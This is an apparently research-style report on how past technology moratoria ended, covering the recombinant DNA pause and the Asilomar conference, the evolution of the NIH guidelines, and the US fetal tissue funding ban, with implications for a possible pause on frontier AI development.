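# How technology moratoria have ended, and what that suggests about a pause on frontier AI

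## What a technology moratorium is and how one can end

A technology moratorium halts a line of research or the use of a technique, and the people who impose it present it as temporary or open to review. Governments, scientists and companies have imposed moratoria on genetic engineering, nuclear testing, nuclear power and much else, mostly because they feared harm. Many later ended, though not always as planned.

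In March 1988, for example, the US Department of Health and Human Services suspended federal funding for research on transplanting tissue from aborted fetuses, which it described as a temporary measure. That December, a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, found the research acceptable as long as safeguards kept it separate from abortion. An NIH advisory committee recommended lifting the moratorium, according to the agency's *Report to Congress*, but the health secretary extended it indefinitely. An election ended the moratorium four years after the panel reported, when the new president lifted it two days after his inauguration (Clinton, 1993, *Memorandum on Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research*).

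Some researchers and politicians want to pause work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If the pause is meant to be temporary, its supporters need to explain what would end it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global halt that could end once humanity has "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". Earlier moratoria offer some evidence on how often conditions of this kind determine when a moratorium ends.

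### What counts as a moratorium

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria, from territorial claims in Antarctica to research on dangerous viruses, to advise on one for climate engineering (deliberate changes to the global climate to offset warming). They found that most earlier writing described a single case. One of the few exceptions was Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, which compared fetal research, recombinant DNA and gene therapy for a US bioethics commission in 1997.

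The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an emperor could issue an edict letting a debtor delay payment. The debtor still owed the money. The modern word keeps some of that sense, since Herzog and Parson distinguish a moratorium from a ban by the fact that it is provisional. Setting one up requires deciding its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and who has to obey) and its stated condition (what the people imposing it say must be true before it ends). The condition may be a period, such as ten years; a fact about the world, such as a given rise in temperature; or a procedure, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. Even a precise condition may be only a shared expectation, because whoever holds power when it is met decides whether to honour it.

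It is not always clear what counts as a moratorium. In 1999 twelve EU governments announced that they would suspend new approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops, which was enough to block them, yet the EU's official position has been that no moratorium ever existed. Some national bans on nuclear power are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that their sponsors meant them to last. This comparison includes them because parliaments and voters could still reopen the question, and several did.

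### The forms a stop can take

Who can end a moratorium depends a good deal on its form. A statute lasts until the legislature repeals it, or until voters do where the constitution lets them, so the date and vote count are usually on record. A funding rule binds only people who want the money. Herzog and Parson point out that federal limits on US embryo research never stopped the work in laboratories with state or private funds. Some funding rules are part of annual spending bills and lapse unless lawmakers renew them. An official can end others with a signature, as happened with the rule on fetal tissue.

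Scientists can also agree among themselves to stop research, as molecular biologists did in 1974 over recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms). Nobody can fine those who break such an agreement. Scientists keep to it to protect their reputations and because they worry that lawmakers will impose clumsier rules if it fails.

The same worry motivates company pledges. In 1997 President Clinton asked privately funded researchers to refrain from human cloning while a commission studied it. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade body, immediately announced a moratorium and at the same time urged him to oppose "any hastily drafted laws" that might restrict valuable research. A firm that makes such a pledge can also withdraw it on its own, whenever it chooses.

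An agreement between states binds only the states that join it, and sometimes it fails to bind even them. In October 1993, during an international moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea, Russia dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. When critics objected, its environment minister said that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it.

### The ways a stop can end

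"Ended" covers several different outcomes, and they leave the technology in very different positions:

- To lift a moratorium is to end the stop so that the activity may resume, as with fetal tissue in 1993.
- Narrowing frees part of the activity, or turns the stop into a system of permits. The recombinant DNA pause went this way in 1975, when most experiments resumed under safety rules and a few stayed off limits.
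- In a reversal, the body or electorate that imposed the stop later decides the opposite, often by a second vote. Reinstatement is the imposition of a stop again after somebody has lifted it. France resumed nuclear tests in 1995 and soon reinstated its moratorium under international protest.
- A moratorium expires when its term runs out and nobody renews it.
- One party can break it. The nuclear test moratoria that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when testing resumed.
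- It can become permanent, in which case the stop itself survives and only the promise of a review ends.

A moratorium can end by becoming permanent, as the one on dumping radioactive waste at sea did. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, the treaty on marine dumping, adopted a voluntary moratorium until experts could report on the risks two years later. The experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste, and the parties then extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed a new panel. After six years, that panel found no evidence of significant harm, but it surrounded the finding with general remarks about protecting the sea, and both sides quoted it. Meanwhile, Britain had dropped its plans to continue dumping after its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste, and Japan and the United States had come to support a binding ban. In 1993 the parties voted for a ban, with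 five abstentions and no votes against, although the panel's finding had, if anything, favoured resuming.

By contrast, a moratorium on drilling near the US–Mexican maritime boundary in the Gulf of Mexico ended much as the two governments had intended. A 2000 treaty barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of the boundary for ten years, because Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared reservoirs from the US side. The governments extended the ban to 2014, agreed on joint development in the meantime, and let drilling leases go ahead.

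Herzog and Parson explain differences like this one by purpose. Some moratoria exist to manage a risk, and they can end when somebody has assessed the risk and found a way to control it. Bargaining moratoria, like the one in the Gulf, suspend a tempting or provocative act while parties with well-understood interests negotiate, and they can end with a deal. When people object on principle, for example because they think killing whales or destroying embryos is wrong, no assessment can satisfy them, and a moratorium is a partial victory in a dispute that continues.

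Most hard cases mix objections on principle with worries about risk. People who object on principle often lack the votes for a ban, so they seek allies who worry about risk, and the resulting moratorium carries a condition about risk. When the risk assessment arrives, the objectors on principle have no reason to accept it. The International Whaling Commission's scientists have repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without endangering them, and opponents of whaling have responded by criticising the scientists' methods. A stated condition is therefore weak evidence of what would satisfy the people behind a moratorium, and it helps to know who they were and what else they wanted.

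### Candidate causes, and triggers

Five causes come up repeatedly in explanations of why moratoria end, and the cases add another. The first is new evidence that the activity is safer than people feared, or that they can control it. Most stated conditions for ending a moratorium depend on such evidence. Demographic and economic pressure builds as going without the technology becomes harder, for example when an ageing population wants treatments or a country runs short of electricity. Generational turnover changes public opinion as younger people replace older ones, with no individual changing their mind. Distinguishing it from persuasion requires surveys that follow age groups over time, because the two look the same in a single poll. Salient testimony is a personal account, usually from a patient or victim, that moves decision-makers more than statistics do.

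Institutional drift is a gradual change in what a rule does, or in who applies it, without any decision to repeal it, which makes it harder to see. It can loosen a restriction or tighten one. For example, US regulations of 1975 allowed federally funded embryo research after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so the same regulations then blocked the research.

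Competition between rivals can also end a moratorium. A party may resume because a rival has resumed, or because it suspects that a rival never stopped. In AI, a pause might cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, in which the developer runs very large amounts of data through it. Chip factories could keep working during such a pause. The computing power that accumulated, called a hardware overhang, could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, and a developer who expected such a jump would also have a reason to prepare for it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for precedents in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 cost curves. The group, which researches the future of AI, would expect an overhang to build up during pauses that come from outside an industry.

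Each of these causes can be at work for years before a moratorium ends, so it helps to separate the trigger from the underlying cause. The trigger is the event that sets the date of the ending, and the underlying cause is the slower change that made the ending possible. The trigger for ending the fetal tissue moratorium was a new president taking office. Finding the underlying cause requires asking why he wanted to end the moratorium and why he was able to. As a rough test, if the moratorium would probably have ended within a few years without the event, the event was only a trigger. Triggers tend to get too much credit because they have dates and make the news.

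The same distinction applies to how restrictions begin. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on whether protest could slow AI, traces Europe's turn against GM crops partly to events in 1997 and 1998 and partly to campaigners who had been organising since the 1980s and could exploit those events when they came. The essay also measures the influence of protest in a way that carries over to endings, as a difference between two probabilities:

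influence = P(outcome with the cause) − P(outcome without it)

An earlier version in effect set the probability of the outcome with protests at 100%, because the outcome had happened. The writer changed the measure after a reader objected that an unlikely event can still occur. The new estimates are that protest raised the probability of the EU's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and that of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These are guesses, based on a few hours' reading per case. The reader's point also applies to the end of a moratorium, which may not have been inevitable even though it happened.

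### Existing catalogues and the choice of cases

Two collections of cases where people held a technology back already exist, and both grew out of interest in AI. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, draws on a survey for which he had gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further study. The cases vary widely. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had banned them. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace, and that people can misread them by later assuming the technology could never have worked.

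He groups his examples by the reason for restraint, such as legal uncertainty, local taste, government policy, bureaucratic infighting or treaty commitments. He cites a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns as an example of policy from above but does not explain how it ended.

The other collection comes from AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm it would have done to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers investigated (climate engineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers) and about a dozen that they did not. For each of the three, it records the actors, the value forgone, the period and the explanation.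 It has no entry for an ending, and all three periods run to the present.

One of those entries, on climate engineering, does contain an ending of sorts. Its period is dated 2006, when the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by publishing on the subject. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. The project reasonably counts the episode as restraint, since nobody has deployed the technology, but the taboo on research had broken down. Korzekwa's lessons mostly concern what makes restraint hold, such as social norms, the influence of a few prestigious scientists, and the long memory of accidents and scandals. He also doubts how strong the temptations were, because it is often unclear who could have captured the gains.

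This report compares seven cases and groups of cases: the recombinant DNA pause, US funding bans on fetal tissue and embryonic stem cell research, moratoria on GM crops, national bans on nuclear power, nuclear test moratoria, the stops on gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous), and recent restrictions on AI. They stand out because something changed in each, which is also their main weakness as evidence. A moratorium that stays quietly in force for forty years gets little news coverage and gives researchers little reason to study its ending. By contrast, Herzog and Parson did not require that their twelve moratoria had ended. Each had to be an actual suspension since about the middle of the twentieth century that at least some supporters meant to be conditional or temporary, with enough public debate and scholarship to study. At least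 four of the twelve were still in force when they wrote: those on Antarctic territorial claims, Antarctic mining, commercial whaling and, for nearly all nuclear-armed states, weapons tests.

The seven cases can show how moratoria end, but the share of them that ended is not an estimate of how often moratoria end. The sample probably also favours causes that leave a record, such as a vote or a patient's testimony, over drift, which may leave none. Two cases in which the restriction has lasted partly offset the first problem: Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops, and Germany's exit from nuclear power, which the government decided on in 2011 and completed in 2023. They help test each proposed cause, because a pressure that ended a moratorium in one country but was just as strong in Switzerland or Germany cannot be the whole explanation.

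## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists proposed a moratorium that lasted about seven months. The rules that replaced it took another seven years to loosen, and most of the dispute about what ended the restrictions concerns that period.

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that floats free inside a bacterium. The same enzyme cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a fly or a person. In a test tube, some of the plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. Bacteria take in the altered plasmids and copy them every time they divide, so the scientist soon has large amounts of the foreign piece to study. That piece is usually a gene or less, under a thousandth of the bacterium's own DNA, according to *Development of the National Institutes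 of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an official history (Talbot, 1983).

Nearly all the researchers used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. In 1971 Berg was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to warn him against putting such a virus into a gut bacterium, and Berg postponed that step. Katja Grace's 2015 study of the episode cites cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example of what people feared. Many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and had little practice in handling germs, which added to the concern.

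At a conference in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

### What the scientists asked for

In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where they did not already have it. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Berg and colleagues did not ask anyone to stop splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, only to weigh such plans carefully. They also asked the director of NIH to set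 up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they had few data and were acting on potential risk.

The pause was to last until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate methods of stopping the new molecules from spreading. A looser version of this condition, near the end of the letter, required only an attempted evaluation and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Neither version specified who would decide whether the condition had been met.

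As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied. Britain's Medical Research Council went further than the letter and in effect banned the experiments. One supplier of the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred work (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent colleagues around the world a sixteen-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he had already begun.

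### Asilomar

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 participants and sixteen journalists. Nobody had yet evaluated the hazards, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues conceded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that evaluation had proved "extremely difficult". On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

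The main change was an idea about containment. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued for breeding bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would not matter. Some of the scientists who worked on a virus called lambda stayed up that night and designed a safer version on paper by morning. The organisers then matched the strictness of the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. Berg later recalled that this turned the debate around, since participants could stop arguing about whether to allow the whole field. The pause therefore ended under the second part of its condition, but on the promise of safer organisms that did not yet exist.

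The scientists were also worried about who would decide if they did not. On the last evening a panel of lawyers described how injured workers might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thought the session made the participants more determined to decide for themselves. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that July, was not a neutral historian, but he had no reason to invent a motive that reflects rather poorly on his allies.

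The next morning Brenner forced a vote on a motion that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". It passed overwhelmingly. About four or five people voted against the organisers' full statement, which most attendees had seen only that morning. They included Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, urged the conference in an open letter to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

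Most experiments could now resume, including many with animal viruses, under one of four levels of containment. Three kinds remained off limits: splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The day after the conference, the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Peterson dates the return to lab work to mid-1976, so the moratorium may have lasted longer in practice than it did officially.

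### From the guidelines to the Cambridge moratorium

It took sixteen months to turn the conference statement into usable rules. The committee produced a draft in the summer of 1975, but many scientists thought it was weaker than the Asilomar agreement, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the recommendations they replaced.

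NIH set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 drew air inwards through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, people worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered on the way out. Three more levels described the organism. EK1 meant the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened version, with no more than about one bacterium in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal feeding tests to confirm that survival rate, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. NIH rated each type of experiment on both scales. It still banned a few, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment, which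 became an issue again with genetically modified crops.

The guidelines applied only to recipients of federal money, and they did not end the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both wanted to do the work. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at the two universities and appointed a board of residents to study the problem. Its members were a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker, a community worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

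The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The city council agreed in February and passed an ordinance that included health monitoring. Princeton, Berkeley and a few other places later made the guidelines mandatory as well.

Few moratoria in this comparison ended as neatly as this one. The council had set a term and named a board to advise it at the end. Both mattered, because the board had no better data on the hazards than the scientists at Asilomar. It is harder to know how much the outcome depended on the universities having nationally approved rules to offer. A council facing the same question in the summer of 1974 would have had no such rules to adopt.

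### The evidence for relaxing the rules

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson wrote that within six months the NIH guidelines "clearly needed revision", but that they then stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while the science grew. He blamed the molecular biologists for not consulting infection experts, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic, and NIH for issuing rules without a procedure for changing them.

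Some of the evidence came from chi 1776, a strain that Curtiss bred and named for the bicentennial of American independence. It needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, and bile and sunlight killed it. NIH certified it as an EK2 organism, which fulfilled Brenner's promise, but it was hard to grow. The strain provided evidence only about containment, because a weakened host makes an accident less likely to spread but does not show whether the foreign DNA would have been harmful.

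In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider K-12 itself. According to Talbot, they agreed that it is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot turn it into a disease-causing germ. Much of the evidence they reviewed was old. Two British bacteriologists had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 is poor at passing plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thought the debate there had moved too fast for people to take such points in. The Falmouth meeting therefore changed minds partly because it consulted different experts. It did less to ease the worry, held by some scientists who accepted that K-12 could not survive in the gut, that it might pass its new genes to a hardier strain before it died.

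Virologists met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 and discussed the cancer viruses. They concluded that viral DNA inside E. coli K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less dangerous.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours, so that even a rare infection would show up. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the live bacteria did not become infected. Some purified DNA containing two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. Supporters found this strongly reassuring, while critics replied that the researchers had found a real route of infection and had tried only one virus.

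Opponents of the research sued in May 1977 to block the experiment, and a judge did not refuse an injunction until March 1978. Fredrickson described the problem more generally in his 1991 essay, noting that the experiments scientists had put off as potentially hazardous were the ones that would eventually supply the answers.

NIH issued the revised guidelines in December 1978, after two published drafts, two public hearings and 170 letters on the second draft. They took effect on 2 January 1979. NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those it judged least hazardous. It also let anyone propose a change to the guidelines, which its advisory committee would discuss in public. The committee was enlarged to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

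After that, NIH revised its guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it eased the requirements for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another biologist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected this, and in April 1982 NIH issued simpler guidelines that were still mandatory for the institutions it funded but exempted many more experiments.

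### Commerce, Congress and control

Susan Wright, a historian of science, disputes that the evidence drove these changes. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she argues that so much scientific uncertainty remained throughout the period that nobody could have determined the right policy from the data. She attributes the loosening to the interests of the biotechnology industry and leading researchers, a growing political mood against regulation, and early decisions about who would take part. In her account, Asilomar mattered because its organisers treated the hazards as a technical question for biologists to settle.

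Her explanation can be compared with the order of events.

| Date | Rules and evidence | Politics and business |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1976 | Guidelines in force since June | Drug companies seek changes to the rules |
| Early 1977 | Committee begins a revision (January) | First bill in the Senate (February) |
| June to December 1977 | Falmouth; first draft revision; public hearing | Scientists lobby against the bills |
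| 1978 | Ascot (January); second draft (July); final version (December) | Bills stall; bacteria make human insulin (September) |
| Early 1979 | Revision takes effect; polyoma results appear in print | |
| 1980 | Further easing for K-12 (January) | Genentech sells shares to the public (October) |

The two famous commercial events came too late to explain the first big relaxation. NIH had already published both drafts of the revision when Genentech, a young California company, and its partners announced that bacteria had made human insulin. Genentech's flotation, in which the share price more than doubled within an hour, came almost two years after the revision.

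But firms take an interest before they have a product. Soon after June 1976, Stanford University asked the government to review its policy on patenting recombinant DNA inventions, which led to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). By the autumn of 1977, Park and Thacher (1977) were complaining in *Dealing With Experts* that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street. Fredrickson's staff met drug companies while finishing the revision. This doesn't show that commerce changed a particular rule, but it does make the late arrival of insulin weak evidence against Wright.

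Congress's role is harder to judge. Fredrickson counted twelve bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977–78, and Talbot counted sixteen in its first year alone. None reached the floor of either chamber. Scientists fought them hard, partly because early versions carried heavy penalties, and legislators lost interest during 1977 and 1978. The threat of legislation seems to have both helped and hindered efforts to relax the rules. It gave biologists a reason to argue that the danger was small, but it also gave NIH a reason to move slowly and in public, since a hasty relaxation could have revived the bills. Once the threat had faded, the rules loosened much faster. That pattern fits Wright's account better than one in which each easing followed a new finding.

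The timing of the risk research also fits this account. The first task the 1974 letter proposed for the NIH committee was an experimental programme to evaluate the hazards. NIH issued a final plan for such a programme in September 1979, nine months after the major relaxation took effect. The polyoma results were not published until that year either, although officials may well have known them sooner.

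Wright's strongest evidence may be the comparison with Britain. The British advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, but the American committee did not. Between 1976 and 1978 the two countries' policies differed, although their scientists could read the same papers. This suggests that membership shaped the rules. After 1978 the policies converged, as worries about international competitiveness outweighed the unions' reservations. The reason for the convergence is less clear, because reassuring data were accumulating in both countries while commercial pressure grew.

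The dates suggest that the 1974 pause ended for different reasons from those that later loosened the rules. The main reasons to restart were scientific ambition, a plausible plan for containment and the fear of regulation by others. Safety data and commerce contributed little, and Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the technique had no practical application yet. The revision of 1979 began with researchers' frustration at their own rules, and Falmouth gave NIH a respectable basis for it. Commercial interest probably sped up the exemptions of 1980 to 1982, but the rules for K-12 would probably have loosened within a few years without it, because the feared accident kept not happening. Talbot reported that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones with no demonstrated hazard, a record nobody could have assembled during the moratorium.

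### The committee's later history

The 1979 guidelines provided for their own eventual elimination, and Fredrickson imagined them one day "preserved under glass". NIH never eliminated them. The rules stayed in force while the people applying them changed, a fairly pure case of institutional drift. In 1979 discretion began to move from NIH to safety committees at each university, and in June 1981 the NIH director gave the head of one of the agency's institutes the final decision on changes.

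Meanwhile, by 1990, the advisory committee was considering an experiment to put a marker gene into cancer patients, and reviewing such human trials became its most visible job. In July 1996 the director of NIH proposed abolishing the committee. Patient groups, companies, ethicists and others sent 71 written comments (NIH, 1997), and that November the agency proposed a compromise that would shrink the committee from 25 members to 15 (NIH, 1996). In October 1997, approval of human gene transfer passed to the Food and Drug Administration, and the committee kept only the discussion of novel cases (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1997). NIH narrowed even that role in 2016. In 2019 it ended the committee's review of individual trials and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, with a general role advising on emerging biotechnology.

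The committee that scientists asked for in 1974 lasted 45 years in name, and acted as a gatekeeper for perhaps half that time. Objections in 1996 delayed the change but did not prevent it. Each step was small and had a sensible reason, usually that another regulator was already doing the work, and opponents never had a single date on which to defend the whole arrangement.

People still cite the early years as a model. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that governance like that of genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. But the scientists' self-regulation relied on NIH, which paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the 1970s and could withdraw the money. Private companies came under the guidelines only if they volunteered.

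In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, under the title "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The meeting celebrated the 1975 conference but also broadened it. The organisers invited many more people from outside laboratory science and scheduled discussions of pathogen research, the use of AI in biology, and biological weapons. Baltimore had ruled biological weapons out of order when he opened the first conference.

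## US funding bans on fetal tissue and embryonic stem cell research

Supporters of the US bans on funding research with fetal tissue and human embryos objected to abortion and to destroying embryos. Safety data therefore had little bearing on the dispute, unlike in the recombinant DNA pause, where scientists worried about accidents. People with Parkinson's disease, parents of diabetic children and a few famous actors asked Congress to fund the research. The bans are therefore a favorable test of whether vivid personal testimony can end a moratorium.

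### The 1988 moratorium on transplants

Parkinson's disease kills the brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Immature cells from fetal brains can grow into replacements, and by the mid-1980s surgeons in other countries had begun transplanting them into patients. In 1986 neurosurgeons at NIH designed their own study. NIH director James Wyngaarden could have approved it himself, and some of his staff urged him to. He referred it to the health department instead, warning that the press might accuse the government of encouraging abortion.

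Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, responded with the moratorium of March 1988, which was to last until outside advisers had considered ten questions, most of them about abortion. It did not affect NIH's other fetal tissue research, on which the agency had spent about $11 million the year before. Childress, one of the 21 advisers, describes what followed in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. NIH picked a chairman whom conservatives could trust, a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion, and gave seats to three other prominent opponents of abortion.

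The panel argued mostly about whether using the tissue made researchers complicit in abortion. James Burtchaell, a Notre Dame theologian, compared a researcher who collects tissue from an abortionist every week to a banker who accepts drug dealers' deposits because the trade will go on anyway. The majority replied that surgeons can use organs from murder victims without approving of murder. It also thought it very unlikely that a woman would choose an abortion because researchers could use the tissue. That December the panel approved federal support 18 to 3, subject to twelve guidelines.

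That met Windom's condition, but he left office that month without acting on the report. Louis Sullivan, the new health secretary, extended the funding ban indefinitely in November 1989. His assistant secretary, James Mason, had argued that people could take federal support as an endorsement of abortion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stand by Key Official Signals Extension of Ban on Funds*. Sullivan added that private money could pay for the research.

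Officials kept calling the ban provisional partly because that made it easier to defend. The department had extended it "indefinitely", which Mason told Congress differed little from "permanently", although it left some room for new information. A permanent ban would have required formal rulemaking with public comment, which opponents could have challenged in court. Even so, the department's own lawyer thought the extension had a "shaky legal base". Fletcher (1992) documents these exchanges in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*. He had run the bioethics programme at NIH's hospital and opposed the moratorium, but his account rests on congressional testimony and a leaked memorandum.

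### The Waldens and other witnesses

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, introduced a bill to end the moratorium. In April 1991 his subcommittee heard from Guy Walden, a Baptist minister from Houston, and his wife Terri, who both opposed abortion. They had lost two children to a rare enzyme deficiency, and doctors had advised Terri to abort fetuses that had it. She had instead let surgeons transplant fetal liver cells into her unborn son, Nathan. Walden told the subcommittee that he considered the operation consistent with his beliefs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents Tell of Fetus-to-Fetus Therapy Choice* (1991).

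Clyde Holloway, a Louisiana Republican, was unmoved and compared the couple's choice to using stolen goods while condemning theft. The emotion of the day may also have hidden a weakness in the testimony. Nathan's cells came from a tubal pregnancy, which cannot produce a living child and which doctors end to protect the mother. President George H. W. Bush later accepted such pregnancies as a source of tissue. The Waldens' story therefore supported fetal transplants in general but did little to justify using tissue from elective abortions, which the bill would have allowed.

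Some conservatives who opposed abortion supported the bill. *The Case of the Missing Moratorium*, a hostile account on the website of the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, acknowledges that two of them, Strom Thurmond of South Carolina and Mark Hatfield of Oregon, spoke for it in the Senate. Thurmond had a daughter with diabetes. His experience probably counts as salient testimony, though he was not a witness at a hearing. Opponents also thought patients had changed the politics. In 1992 a writer in the *Human Life Review*, an anti-abortion journal, complained that "many victims of disease" had joined forces with the abortion lobby.

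The votes are weaker evidence of persuasion. In July 1991, three months after the Waldens testified, 274 House members voted for the bill, 16 short of the number needed to override a veto by Fletcher's count. The House approved the final version 260 to 148 the following May. Patients campaigned hard that spring, but support in the House did not grow. Testimony may already have won members over before the first vote, but there is no earlier roll call to compare with, and Waxman's Democrats held a large majority anyway.

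Support in the Senate was much broader. In the spring of 1992 Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, proposed to allow only tissue from miscarriages and ectopic pregnancies (those outside the womb). Senators rejected his amendment 77 to 22 (COSSA, 1992). They then passed the bill with 87 votes, and 85 senators supported the final version in June.

### The veto and the 1992 election

Bush vetoed the bill on 23 June 1992. In his veto message, he argued that many Americans found the research morally repugnant and that funding it might legitimise abortion (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). He also pointed to a tissue bank he had ordered in May, which would collect tissue only from miscarriages and ectopic pregnancies. His health officials had assured him that these sources would supply enough, but researchers disputed whether such tissue was usable. His offer of an alternative suggests that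 patients had made it politically difficult for him simply to refuse.

The House voted 271 to 156 to override President George H. W. Bush's veto of the fetal tissue research bill, 14 votes short of the required two-thirds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Veto of Fetal Tissue Research Bill Upheld* (1992). Seven months later, President Bill Clinton lifted the moratorium by memorandum. He signed four other memoranda on abortion that day, including one that ended a ban on abortion counselling in federally funded clinics. This is strong evidence that the moratorium ended as part of a change in abortion policy, which Clinton would probably have made whether or not any patient had testified.

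Patients did help Clinton's campaign. That June, when he signed the statute confirming his decision, he recalled in *Remarks on Signing the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* that some people had supported him simply because of his position on fetal tissue. They included people whose parents had Parkinson's disease or whose children had diabetes, one of whom now ran the Small Business Administration. But these supporters had chosen a candidate who already agreed with them. Voters in 1992 cared far more about the economy, so the issue is unlikely to have decided the election.

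It is harder to say what would have happened if Bush had won. The new House approved the statute by 290 to 130, slightly more than two-thirds. But that bill also paid for much of NIH's work, and members could vote for it knowing that the president supported it. An amendment specifically on fetal tissue passed by 253 to 173, less than two-thirds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives* column. A second Bush term would probably have brought another close override vote. The testimony therefore seems to have had little effect on when the moratorium ended.

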